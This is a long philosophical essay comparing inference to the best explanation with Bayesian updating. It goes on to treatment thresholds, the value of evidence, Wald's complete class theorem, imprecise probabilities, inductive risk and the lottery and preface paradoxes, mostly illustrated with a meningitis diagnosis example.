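A bettor who used Bayes's rule would buy the ticket back for £80, the price it sold for. Van Fraassen took this argument from David Lewis, and it covers every departure from Bayes's rule.

Douven replied that the loss comes from combining the bonus rule with a policy of accepting any bet that seems fair, and that a bettor who sees the loss coming can decline the last bet. Pettigrew rejects a version of this reply, arguing that the last bet still looks worth taking by the bettor's own probabilities. In the urn case, if the bookmaker offers the ticket at £89, a bettor who values it at £90 has to turn down an apparent bargain. Douven also replied that few people ever meet such a bookmaker, so the bonus rule may have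 advantages that outweigh the risk.

Pettigrew agrees that this weakens the argument about bookmakers and relies instead on one that Peter Brown published in 1976. Suppose a doctor will choose a treatment once a test result arrives. If the result is positive, a doctor who uses Bayes's rule chooses the treatment that, by the prior, does best on average in cases with a positive result. A doctor who uses any other rule chooses one that, by the same prior, does equally well or worse. So before the result arrives, anyone should expect to decide at least as well with Bayes's rule as with any alternative, whatever the decision. That expectation is only as good as the prior, though, and the bonus rule might do better in practice if the prior is poor.

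### Speed against accuracy

Douven tested the two rules with computer simulations of a coin whose chance of landing heads is one of eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both rules start with the eleven values equally probable. For each value, the computer produced 1,000 series of 500 tosses and updated the probabilities after every toss, once with Bayes's rule and once with the bonus rule. Douven recorded when each rule first gave the true value a probability above 90%. For all eleven values, the most common toss at which this happened was earlier with the bonus rule. The same was true when he counted only the cases in which the probability then stayed above 90%.

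A run of heads shows how the bonus rule gains speed but raises the risk of error. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and every toss lands heads, so that "always heads" is the best explanation throughout. With the bonus rule, its probability passes 90% after 8 tosses. With Bayes's rule, it is only 60% at that point and passes 90% after 22 tosses. But a coin that lands heads nine times in ten will land heads on all of its first 8 tosses about 43% of the time, and on all of its first 22 about 10% of the time. Someone who uses the bonus rule is therefore much more likely to be confident and wrong about such a coin. The first tail would correct the mistake, but the person might already have acted on it.

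Douven also compared the accuracy of the two rules over 1,000 series of 1,000 tosses for each value. He used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each hypothesis's probability and its truth value, 1 or 0. After 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 tosses, the bonus rule was more likely to have the better score. But its advantage was usually small, while Bayes's rule was far more accurate when it did better, so Bayes's rule was more accurate on average. Douven concluded that a person may reasonably care more about being closer to the truth most of the time than about average accuracy.

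Pettigrew compares this attitude to giving a drug that is equally likely to help very slightly, help slightly or do terrible harm. The drug helps in two cases out of three, but nobody should give it. He also shows that Douven's measure of speed can favour absurd rules. In his version, with an urn of ten balls, someone following one such rule waits for ten draws, becomes certain that the urn matches them exactly, and never changes their mind. If they are ever right, they are right at the tenth draw, earlier than someone using Bayes's rule or the bonus rule is likely to succeed.

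Douven's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the simulations concern explanation at all. The eleven hypotheses about the coin are equally simple and general, so the "best explanation" is just the hypothesis that makes the tosses most probable, and Bayes's rule already takes that probability into account. The reviewer suggests that the bonus rule amounts to using Bayes's rule with a threshold for drawing conclusions lower than 90%. In the run of heads, a person who used Bayes's rule and stopped at 59% would have announced the same result at the same toss. The match may not be exact for other series, because the bonuses accumulate, but the lower threshold does seem to explain most of the speed. A researcher who needs quick answers can lower the threshold and keep accurate probabilities.

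In *Assessing inference to the best explanation posteriors*, De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025) replaced the coin with a simulated stock market whose traders follow four strategies. The hypotheses were 289 combinations of values for two unknown numbers describing one of the strategies, all equally probable at the start. They simulated each combination 10,000 times to see what prices it tends to produce. They treated five of the combinations in turn as the true one, in two versions of the market and with two measures of accuracy, giving 20 tests. The most successful method multiplied P(E | H) by P(H | E) for each hypothesis, then rescaled the scores to add up to 1. It came first in 15 tests, and Bayes's rule came first in 3.

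This is weaker support for explanation than it seems. When all the priors are equal, that method gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to P(E | H) squared, which is what Bayes's rule would give if the same evidence had arrived twice. Counting evidence twice helps when the evidence points towards the truth but does harm when it is misleading, as ordinary evidence sometimes is. De Pretis and colleagues chose as evidence the prices that the true combination produces most often, whereas Brown's argument averages over all the evidence that might have turned up. Many of the differences were also small. In one test the error was 0.964 against 0.974 for Bayes's rule, and for four of the five true combinations every method gave its highest probability to a wrong combination. De Pretis and colleagues reject sweeping claims that either approach is superior.

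### One black ball, two explanations

Explanations also come at different levels. We can explain a war by what the leaders wanted or by a long rivalry between the two countries. Climenhaga (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, shows that rules for inferring the best explanation can give contradictory answers at different levels from the same evidence. In his example, somebody chooses one of four urns, each containing four balls, by tossing a fair coin twice. If the first toss is heads, the second selects either urn 1, with no black balls, or urn 4, with four. If the first toss is tails, the second selects either urn 2, with two black balls, or urn 3, with three. You draw a black ball from the chosen urn.

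The best explanation among the urns is urn 4, which made a black ball certain. The best explanation among the results of the first toss is tails, which gave a black ball a probability of 5/8, compared with 1/2 for heads. But urn 4 can be chosen only after heads, so anyone who follows the plain rule must accept two claims that cannot both be true. The closeness rule leads to the same conflict, since urn 4 cannot be closest to the truth among the urns if tails is closer to the truth than heads.

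The good-enough rule avoids the problem in this case if it requires an explanation to be more probable than not, since urn 4 has a posterior of only 4/9. But Climenhaga constructs a murder case with three questions: who did it, why, and whether the killer planned it. The best answer to each has a probability of 2/3, yet the three answers cannot all be true. With more questions, he can produce the same inconsistency for any threshold short of certainty.

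The bonus rule gives contradictory probabilities. With a bonus of 1/8, tails has a probability of 7/11 and urn 4 has 6/11, which add up to more than 1 even though only one of them can be true. The reasoner could apply the bonus to only one of the questions and derive the other answer from it, but then the answer depends on which question gets the bonus. Heads comes out more probable than tails if the bonus goes to the urns, and less probable if it goes to the toss. By Bayes's rule, tails has a probability of 5/9 and urn 4 has 4/9, whichever question comes first. This inconsistency seems a more serious objection to the bonus rule than the Dutch book, because it arises without a bookmaker or a change of mind over time.

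### How people update

People may still reason in this way, whether or not they should. Schupbach showed 26 people urn A, with 30 black balls and 10 white, and urn B, with 15 black and 25 white. He tossed a coin to choose an urn, did not say which, and drew ten balls without replacement. After each draw, the participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and estimated the probability that he had chosen urn A.

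Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, report that in these data the probabilities calculated with Bayes's rule accounted for 83% of the variation in the participants' estimates. Adding the participants' judgements of the two explanations raised this to 90%, an improvement far too large to attribute to chance. The calculated probability remained an important predictor, so the participants were also taking the numbers into account.

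It is less clear what participants meant by a good explanation. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that they may have been reporting how plausible each urn seemed. Their ratings would then help to predict their probability estimates even if explanation played no part in their reasoning. Schupbach could have tested this by asking them to give reasons for their ratings.

Evidence is mixed on whether attention to explanation makes people more accurate. Douven found in 2016 that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to estimate probabilities better. But the Stanford Encyclopedia entry also cites Tania Lombrozo's finding that people sometimes greatly overrate simple explanations. It cites other experiments in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event overestimated how likely it was.

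### Explanation within Bayes's rule

Lipton thought that explanation and Bayes's rule could work together, because thinking about explanations can help people set the probabilities the rule needs. Pettigrew gives an example from his childhood. He and his friend Robert saw a shadow leaving a bathroom they had thought was empty. Robert concluded that it was a ghost, and Pettigrew concluded that they had failed to notice Robert's mother going in. Each inferred the explanation that seemed best to him. In terms of Bayes's rule, Robert may have given ghosts a higher prior than Pettigrew did, or thought that a ghost, if there was one, was quite likely to appear in that way.

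A more modest suggestion is that explanation helps people estimate probabilities when they have no figures. A doctor may not know how often a rare infection causes a stiff neck. But if the infection inflames the membranes around the spinal cord, which stretch when the neck bends, the doctor can reasonably guess that it often does. Used this way, explanation needs no bonus, because its contribution is already included in the probability of the symptoms given the disease.

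It is harder to say how explanation should determine priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry imagines a Bayesian who gives the best explanation a high prior for no reason, as most Bayesians allow. It is unclear what this person should change if told to take explanation into account. Jonathan Weisberg has proposed that explanatory considerations could determine how to divide up the possibilities before treating them as equally probable. Carnap's formula also depends on this choice. Weisberg admits that he cannot say exactly how explanation would settle it.

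William Roche and Elliott Sober (2013) argued that once we know an observation is true, learning that a hypothesis would explain it does not make the hypothesis any more probable. Suppose the doctor's records show that 31% of patients with the three symptoms have bacterial meningitis. If the doctor then learns how meningitis stiffens the neck, the doctor's estimate should stay at 31%, since the records already reflect whatever the disease does.

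This is convincing when the frequencies are known. When they are not, learning that a disease would produce a symptom can change the doctor's estimate of how often the two occur together, and so the probability of the disease. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston also replied that an explanation can make a probability more stable, so that later evidence changes it less. A doctor who understands how meningitis stiffens the neck would be slower to abandon the 31% figure after a few unusual cases. Both points concern what the reasoner knows when assigning the probabilities, so neither supports adding a bonus on top of Bayes's rule.

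### Defending abduction by abduction

In the 1980s Richard Boyd argued from the success of science that abduction is reliable:

1. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments and weigh evidence.
2. These methods have led to theories that predict more and more accurately.
3. The best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are approximately true.
4. Scientists reached most of those theories by abduction.
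5. So abduction is reliable.

Larry Laudan and Arthur Fine objected that step 3 is itself an inference to the best explanation. Psillos replied that the argument is rule-circular, like the inductive defence of induction, but that this is harmless as long as using the rule does not guarantee a conclusion in its favour. He has a point, since abduction might have led to a different explanation of the success of science. Van Fraassen's explanation is that scientists discard theories that predict badly, so the surviving theories predict well whether or not they are true. But if that explanation is as good as Boyd's, step 3 fails.

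The Stanford Encyclopedia entry tests Psillos's defence with an imaginary community that always infers the worst explanation. The community's scientific theories fail constantly. The worst explanation of these failures is that inferring the worst explanation is reliable, so its members conclude that their rule is reliable. Their argument is no more circular than Boyd's. Salmon's defence of counter-induction works the same way.

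Psillos has an answer, because he also requires that people have no reason to doubt the rule, and this community has ample reason to. But people who rely on abduction have some reason for doubt too, since it led Le Verrier to infer a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist. Nobody has said how many such failures would be too many. The condition therefore makes the defence depend on how often abduction has succeeded. Psillos regards the argument as reassurance for people who already trust abduction, and it can do little more.

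Several philosophers, including Douven, have suggested defending abduction by its track record. Each success, such as the discovery of Neptune, would support the claim that abduction is reliable, much as each black raven supports the claim that all ravens are black. This argument uses induction but not abduction, so it could persuade someone who doubts only abduction. It also needs a fair sample, and the cases philosophers usually cite are famous because they succeeded. A hospital could collect a fairer sample by comparing every diagnosis its doctors made before the laboratory results with what the laboratory later found. The success rate would apply to those doctors and the diseases they usually see, and would provide very little evidence about abduction in astronomy.

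## Acting on conclusions that may be false

A hospital that knew how often its doctors' diagnoses were right would still have to decide when to act on one. That decision depends on what happens if the diagnosis is false, so a diagnosis that is probably wrong can justify starting treatment, and a conclusion that is 90% probable can be too uncertain to justify giving a drug.

### What deduction can rule out

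A doctor who acts only on what follows deductively from what they know can still reject some options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the facts turn out to be, and better in at least one possible case. Suppose the patient once had a life-threatening reaction to penicillin, and the hospital has a second antibiotic, from another family, that works just as well as ceftriaxone against meningitis. Ceftriaxone risks a fatal reaction whether or not the patient has meningitis, so the second drug dominates it, and the doctor can rule out ceftriaxone without any opinion about the diagnosis.

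The doctor cannot use dominance to choose between giving the second drug and giving nothing. The drug is better if the patient has meningitis, but otherwise withholding it is better because that spares the patient the side effects. Most hard decisions are like this, since people rarely consider an option that is worse in every case.

Even in rejecting ceftriaxone, the doctor ignored some possibilities, such as a mistaken record or an undiscovered allergy to the second drug. If the doctor counts every case that the evidence does not strictly exclude, ceftriaxone is no longer dominated. A doctor who used only deduction could therefore rule out almost nothing.

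### The treatment threshold

To choose between the remaining options, the doctor needs to know how probable the disease is and how much is at stake. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, two American physicians, worked out how probable a disease has to be before treatment is worthwhile. Let *p* be its probability, *B* the gain from treating a patient who has it, and *C* the harm of treating one who does not, both compared with leaving the same patient untreated. The expected gain from treatment weights each outcome by its probability:

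p × B − (1 − p) × C.

This is positive when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which we can rearrange as

p > C / (B + C).

Suppose that *B* is 30 and *C* is 1, so that missing a case of meningitis is thirty times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. The threshold is then 1/31, or about 3%. The doctor's earlier estimate, from the three symptoms, was 4 in 13, or about 31%. Among 1,300 such patients, 400 have meningitis and 900 do not, so treating everyone gains 400 × 30 − 900 × 1 = 11,100. The doctor should therefore treat, although the diagnosis is probably wrong.

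The figures need not be exact. The less generous estimate of 18% is also well above the 3% threshold, and even if *C* were 10, the threshold would be 25%, still below 31%. However, as *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic* (2017) points out, the formula covers the risk of a wrong diagnosis but not the risk that treatment fails. If the drug works in only half of the patients who need it, and a failed treatment is no worse than none, the average gain falls from 30 to 15 and the threshold rises to 1/16, about 6%.

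Now suppose the stakes are reversed. A patient with a mild penicillin allergy has a minor infection, which another drug would cure a day or two later than ceftriaxone. The conclusion "this patient can safely take ceftriaxone" is again 90% probable. If it is true, ceftriaxone saves the patient a day or two of illness, a gain of 1. If it is false, the patient has a reaction, a loss of 30. The expected gain from ceftriaxone is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 30 = −2.1, so the doctor should use the other drug. With these stakes, the conclusion would have to be about 97% probable to justify acting on it.

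Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, compares acting on a conclusion that may be false to skating on ice that may be too thin. Confidence comes in degrees, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Jeffrey finds the same reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates concedes that inquiry may never lead to knowledge but still recommends it. If knowledge has a value of 1,000 and wasted effort has a value of −1, inquiry is worthwhile even when the probability of success is 0.001. Such arguments depend on whether the large number is justified, and Jeffrey admits that he chose his "for amusement".

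It is less obvious why a doctor with one patient should care about an average. The usual answer relies on a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. According to the summary in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), someone whose preferences among a rich enough set of acts meet a few conditions of coherence chooses as if maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' values. Critics can reject the conditions, and some people who turn down a gamble with unknown odds violate them.

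### Whether to wait for a test

Doctors can also put off a decision until they know more. Suppose the patient cannot take ceftriaxone and the alternative has worse side effects, so *C* is 5. The threshold is now 5/35, about 14%, and treating all 1,300 patients gains 400 × 30 − 900 × 5 = 7,500.

Suppose also that the laboratory can count the white cells in the spinal fluid immediately and at no cost. On the Dutch figures, granulocytes will predominate in 94% of the patients with meningitis (376) and in 20% of the others (180). Treating only these patients gains 376 × 30 − 180 × 5 = 10,380, an improvement of 2,880, or about 2.2 per patient. It avoids giving 720 people a drug they do not need but leaves 24 with meningitis untreated, at least until the next test.

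The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Let f(j, k) be the part of act *j*'s expected utility that comes from the cases in which the test gives result *k*. Someone who decides now has to choose one act for all the results. Someone who waits can choose the best act for each result. So

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k),

because a person who waits is always free to choose the same act every time. Waiting is strictly better unless a single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

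With *C* back at 1, the white-cell count does not help the doctor decide whom to treat. Treating only the patients with mostly granulocytes gains 376 × 30 − 180 × 1 = 11,100, the same as treating everyone. The exact tie is a coincidence of the invented figures. But whenever no result would make the doctor withhold the drug, a test cannot improve the decision to give it, and any delay does harm. This is a good reason for WHO's advice to treat first and test afterwards.

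Pauker and Kassirer extended their method to tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived one threshold below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and another above which the doctor should treat without testing. For the white-cell count with *C* at 5, the thresholds are 3.4% and 69%. With *C* at 1 they are 0.7% and 31%, so this patient is at the upper threshold. Any cost or risk of the test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile.

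Good was answering A. J. Ayer, who asked why we should bet using a horse's probability of winning relative to all our evidence when a different probability, relative to only some of it, is also correct. A doctor might ask the same about a patient whose reference classes each give a different percentage. According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had already proved a result similar to Good's in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

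Skyrms sets out the theorem's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Gathering the evidence must not change the facts, as it would if someone tested whether a match was dry by lighting it. Those who wait must also be sure that they will update by Bayes's rule and then choose the best act. The expectation uses the doctor's present probabilities, so a count that is less informative on this ward than in the Dutch hospitals could make decisions worse.

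Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which values an act by the expected value of its outcome, given that one performs it. Skyrms's example is a version of Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential decision theorist would take only the opaque box. If she could first look inside it, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. The predictor would have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she will presumably refuse to look.

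### Acting as if one had a prior

Thresholds and Good's theorem both start from a probability, and so from a prior. The statistician Abraham Wald studied how far decisions can be assessed without a prior. A decision rule, in his sense, specifies what to do for each possible finding, and for the white-cell count there are four such rules. We can calculate the average loss of each, counting 30 for every case of meningitis left untreated and 5 for every unnecessary treatment.

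| Rule | Average loss if the patient has meningitis | Average loss if not |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 0 | 5 |
| Treat if granulocytes predominate | 1.8 | 1 |
| Treat if they do not | 28.2 | 4 |
| Never treat | 30 | 0 |

Following the count, which means treating only when granulocytes predominate, dominates doing the opposite. Never treating, following the count and always treating do not dominate one another. Never treating is best when the prior (here, the probability before the count) is below 3.4%, following the count is best between 3.4% and 69%, and always treating is best above 69%. These limits are the two test thresholds.

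Wald's complete class theorem shows that when there are finitely many possible states of the world and all losses are finite, every undominated rule minimises the expected loss for some prior. Conversely, any rule that minimises the expected loss for a prior giving every state a positive probability is undominated. If the prior gives some state zero probability, losses in that state do not affect the expected loss, so the rule may be dominated.

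A diagram makes the proof easy to follow when there are two states. Each rule is a point, with its average loss in one state on the horizontal axis and in the other on the vertical. A doctor may also choose between rules by chance, which fills in the area between the points. The undominated rules lie on the lower left edge of this area. Because the area has no dents, we can draw a straight line through any point on that edge with the whole area on one side. The line's slope gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities for which that rule is best.

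With infinitely many states the theorem needs further conditions. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) describes the conditions for one version as weak, but *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) calls those for another "quite strong". The second version requires the possible states and the rules to form compact sets (roughly, sets that have no gaps and do not extend to infinity) and the losses to vary continuously. These conditions exclude even the textbook problem of estimating a quantity from measurements with bell-shaped errors. In that problem, the average of the measurements is undominated. It is not the best estimate for any prior, but it is the limit of the estimates that are best for wider and wider priors. Under conditions that cover this problem, every undominated rule is such a limit,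 but some of these limits are dominated.

The theorem gives a reason, independent of Dutch books, to make decisions that fit some prior. Where its conditions hold, any rule that fits no prior can be replaced by one that does better in some state and worse in none. But the theorem does not require anyone to have a prior in mind, or determine which prior to use. A doctor who never treats is undominated, even on a ward where a third of the patients have meningitis. We also cannot infer a prior from behaviour without knowing the stakes, since a doctor who always treats may think meningitis more than 69% probable, or may think it only 35% probable and the side effects trivial. The theorem also takes the list of states as given, so it does not help if nobody has thought of the true diagnosis.

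### When no single prior is warranted

Sometimes the evidence is compatible with more than one probability. If 60% of a hospital's patients have a stiff neck and 70% have a fever, the proportion with both could be anything from 30% to 60%. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, suggest that in such cases it may be better to use the whole set of compatible probabilities than to pick one.

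People often make choices that no single prior fits. In an example of Daniel Ellsberg's, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents these people's opinions by a set of priors in which the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3.

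With a set of priors, each option has a range of expected values, and the ranges may overlap. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares the proposed rules on a coin that lands heads with a probability somewhere between 28% and 70%. There are six options:

| Option | Pays if heads | Pays if tails | Expected value at 28% | Expected value at 70% |
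|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

No option dominates another. The rules then give four different answers:

- Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which is option 5.
- Γ-maximax chooses the option whose highest expected value is highest, which is option 2.
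- Maximality drops an option only if a single rival has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Option 5 eliminates 4, and option 1 eliminates 6, which leaves 1, 2, 3 and 5.
- E-admissibility, which Isaac Levi proposed, keeps the options that are best at some probability in the range. These are 2 (below 40%), 3 (between 40% and 67%) and 1 (above 67%). Option 5 is never best, although no single rival beats it throughout.

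If the range contains only one probability, all four rules amount to maximising expected utility. Otherwise, maximality and E-admissibility may leave several options and no way to choose among them. Γ-maximin usually selects one, but it is pessimistic. Jeffrey objected to Wald's minimax rule, a close relative that minimises the greatest possible risk, because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear. He allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when.

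The choice of rule often doesn't affect whether the patient is treated. If the doctor can say only that the probability of meningitis is between 18% and 31%, and the threshold is 3%, treatment is the better choice under every prior in the set. The rules can lead to different decisions only when the range includes the threshold, as it would with a range of 10% to 31% and a threshold of 14%. Even then, Γ-maximin depends on how good each outcome is, whereas the threshold formula uses only the differences *B* and *C*. If leaving a patient untreated counts as 0 whether or not the patient is ill, Γ-maximin selects no treatment. If it counts as a loss of 30 when the patient is ill, and treating an ill patient counts as 0, Γ-maximin selects treatment.

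Adam Elga argued in 2010 that sets of priors lead to bad choices over time. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and bet B does the reverse. Taken separately, each has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so Γ-maximin requires refusing both and E-admissibility permits it. But accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga later acknowledged that some rules for sets of priors forbid refusing both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that a rule can legitimately permit the refusals without requiring them, and that the stricter rule has odd consequences elsewhere.

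Good's theorem can fail here too. In a puzzle of Roger White's, a friend knows whether some claim is true and you have no idea. The friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and hides which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads exactly if the claim is true, so your probability for heads changes from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if the negation lands facing up. Before looking, you would accept a bet that wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails, since its expected value is 2.5. After looking, under Γ-maximin you would refuse it, whichever side you saw, so you would pay not to look. This seems a stronger objection to Γ-maximin than to sets of priors themselves, since each prior in the set still satisfies Good's theorem.

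### Who sets the threshold

The formula C/(B + C) depends on a judgement about how bad each mistake would be. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make such judgements too. Since no evidence completely proves a hypothesis, he reasoned, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be ethically. We should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

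Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all, because the same hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes. A batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for a vet to give to pet monkeys but not safe enough for a doctor to give to children. If a scientist accepts or rejects "this batch is free of active virus" once and for all, the answer will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Applying the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet apply their own thresholds.

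Rudner had anticipated this, arguing that to report a probability of 31% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 31%, which still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He is right that a person can be 31% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their own confidence, but a published figure involves more than confidence. The 39% from the Dutch hospitals, for example, leaves out patients whose records of the three symptoms were incomplete. Anyone who uses that figure has to decide that the missing records would not change it much. How carefully to check depends on what the figure is for, so Rudner's argument still applies to the decisions behind a probability.

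Levi instead distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. He held that a scientist who wants only the truth can set a standard of evidence without considering the practical consequences of error. The scientist's standard then does not depend on what is at stake for the doctor or the vet, but a scientist's acceptance of a hypothesis does not settle what either of them should do.

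Jeffrey admitted that his view had difficulties that might be fatal. It requires a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and it does not resemble science as people practise it. Electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them probabilities. Doctors likewise treat it as settled that ceftriaxone is a beta-lactam, because no decision they are likely to face depends on whether that is certain or 99.99% probable.

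## From probable to believed: the lottery and preface paradoxes

*Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) defines accepting a statement as using it as a premise in further arguments, deductive or inductive. Doctors who treat it as settled that ceftriaxone is a beta-lactam have accepted that claim. Someone who bets on heads at even odds has not thereby accepted that the coin will land heads, and a doctor who starts antibiotics on a 31% chance of meningitis has not thereby accepted that the patient has it.

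People who already have probabilities still have reason to accept some claims outright. A full set of probabilities needs too much memory and calculation, as Harman objected, and accepting claims reduces the load. A doctor who faces 300 yes-or-no questions and treats 290 of the answers as settled has only ten left to weigh. Accepted claims also help people plan together. Once the staff on a ward accept that a patient has bacterial meningitis, one nurse can find a bed for the week while another calls the family, and neither has to recalculate anything. A diagnosis is also much quicker to pass on at a change of shift than a probability for every combination of illnesses.

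Bayes's rule seems to supply another reason, because it treats the evidence as certain. Jeffrey proposed a rule that does without this. If *q* is the new probability of the evidence E, then

P_new(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not-E).

Suppose the laboratory, working from a poor sample, is only 80% sure that most of the white cells are granulocytes. The doctor's probability of meningitis would be 68% if they are and 3% if they are not, so it becomes 0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 55%. The doctor can therefore learn from evidence without accepting it, and the reason to accept it is convenience.

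### The threshold view

The obvious way to decide what to accept is to pick a probability threshold, such as 99%, and accept exactly the claims that reach it. The philosopher Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. Philosophers who discuss it usually say "belief" or "outright belief" instead of "acceptance".

In 1961 Henry Kyburg described a lottery that poses a problem for the threshold view. It has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. The probability that ticket 1 loses is 99.9%, so with a threshold of 99% we accept that it loses. The same goes for every other ticket. If we also accept the conjunction of any claims we accept, then we accept that all 1,000 tickets lose, which we know is false.

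The conjunction falls below the threshold well before the contradiction arises. The probability that the first ten tickets all lose is 99%, which just reaches the threshold, but for the first eleven it is 98.9%. Raising the threshold does not avoid the problem, because a larger lottery has the same problem. Lin and Kelly (2012) point out in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* that more than 1/(1 − *t*) tickets are enough for a threshold of *t*, so more than 10,000 are enough for 99.99%.

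David Makinson published a similar paradox in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that other careful authors have made mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain errors. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% probable. The probability that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With a threshold of 95%, she accepts every claim and also that at least one of them is false.

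Some people would refuse to believe that a particular lottery ticket will lose, because the odds are the only evidence for it. The author in the preface paradox is harder to fault for believing each claim in her book. She has good evidence for each one, and she could not have written the book if she believed none of them.

Both paradoxes depend on closing belief under conjunction, which means believing the conjunction of whatever one believes. Arguments from a single premise cause no difficulty, because whatever follows from a claim is at least as probable as the claim. Kelp (2017), in *Lotteries and justification*, presents the lottery as a conflict between three plausible theses:

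- People can justifiably believe highly probable claims.
- If people can justifiably believe each of two claims, they can justifiably believe both together.
- Nobody can justifiably believe a known contradiction.

Kelp argues that we must reject the first thesis, because versions of the paradox arise without the other two. If he is right, restricting conjunction resolves only the best-known version.

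### Restricting conjunction

Kyburg kept the threshold and gave up closure. On his view, for each ticket, we may accept that it will lose without accepting that all of them will. The computer system in *Rational Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2013) works similarly. It accepts a statement when its probability exceeds the break-even point of a bet, much as a doctor treats when the probability of disease exceeds the treatment threshold. The system cannot combine "ticket 1 loses" with "ticket 2 loses", but it can directly calculate the probability that both lose.

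This is consistent, but it loses much of the convenience of acceptance. Suppose a doctor accepts that the patient has bacterial meningitis, that ceftriaxone kills the bacteria responsible, and that this patient can tolerate it. Without closure, the doctor cannot conclude from these claims that ceftriaxone is a suitable treatment, and has to go back to the probabilities first.

Sometimes threshold beliefs are closed under conjunction anyway. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, worked out when this happens. Every possibility that the beliefs leave open must be more probable than all the excluded possibilities put together. One of their examples has four possibilities, which we can relabel as diagnoses:

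| Diagnosis | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bacterial meningitis | 60% |
| Viral meningitis | 30% |
| Cerebral malaria | 5% |
| Influenza | 5% |

With a threshold of 90%, the doctor believes that the patient has one of the two forms of meningitis. The condition holds because even viral meningitis is more probable than malaria and influenza together. Raising the threshold to 95% breaks closure. The doctor then believes that the illness is not malaria and that it is not influenza, but does not believe that it is neither, because that claim is only 90% probable.

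The condition becomes very demanding when many possibilities remain open. If *n* remain open and the excluded ones have a total probability of *x*, each open one must have a probability greater than *x*, so (n + 1) × x is less than 1. The beliefs taken together must then have a probability above n/(n + 1), which is 99% when 99 possibilities are open.

### Beliefs that survive new information

Hannes Leitgeb reached nearly the same condition in a different way. According to Staffel, a critic of his theory, he set out to reconcile three assumptions: that a rational person's beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction, that their degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability, and that the Lockean thesis is true. His central idea is stability. A claim is stable if its probability stays above some level, say one half, whatever we learn that is compatible with it.

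Suppose that learning something means ruling out some of the four diagnoses. "Bacterial meningitis" is stable because it starts at 60%, and ruling out its rivals can only raise its probability. "Some form of meningitis" is also stable. Its probability is lowest if bacterial meningitis is ruled out, and even then viral meningitis has 30 of the remaining 40 points, or 75%. "Meningitis or malaria" is not stable, because learning that the patient has either malaria or influenza would reduce its probability to 50%.

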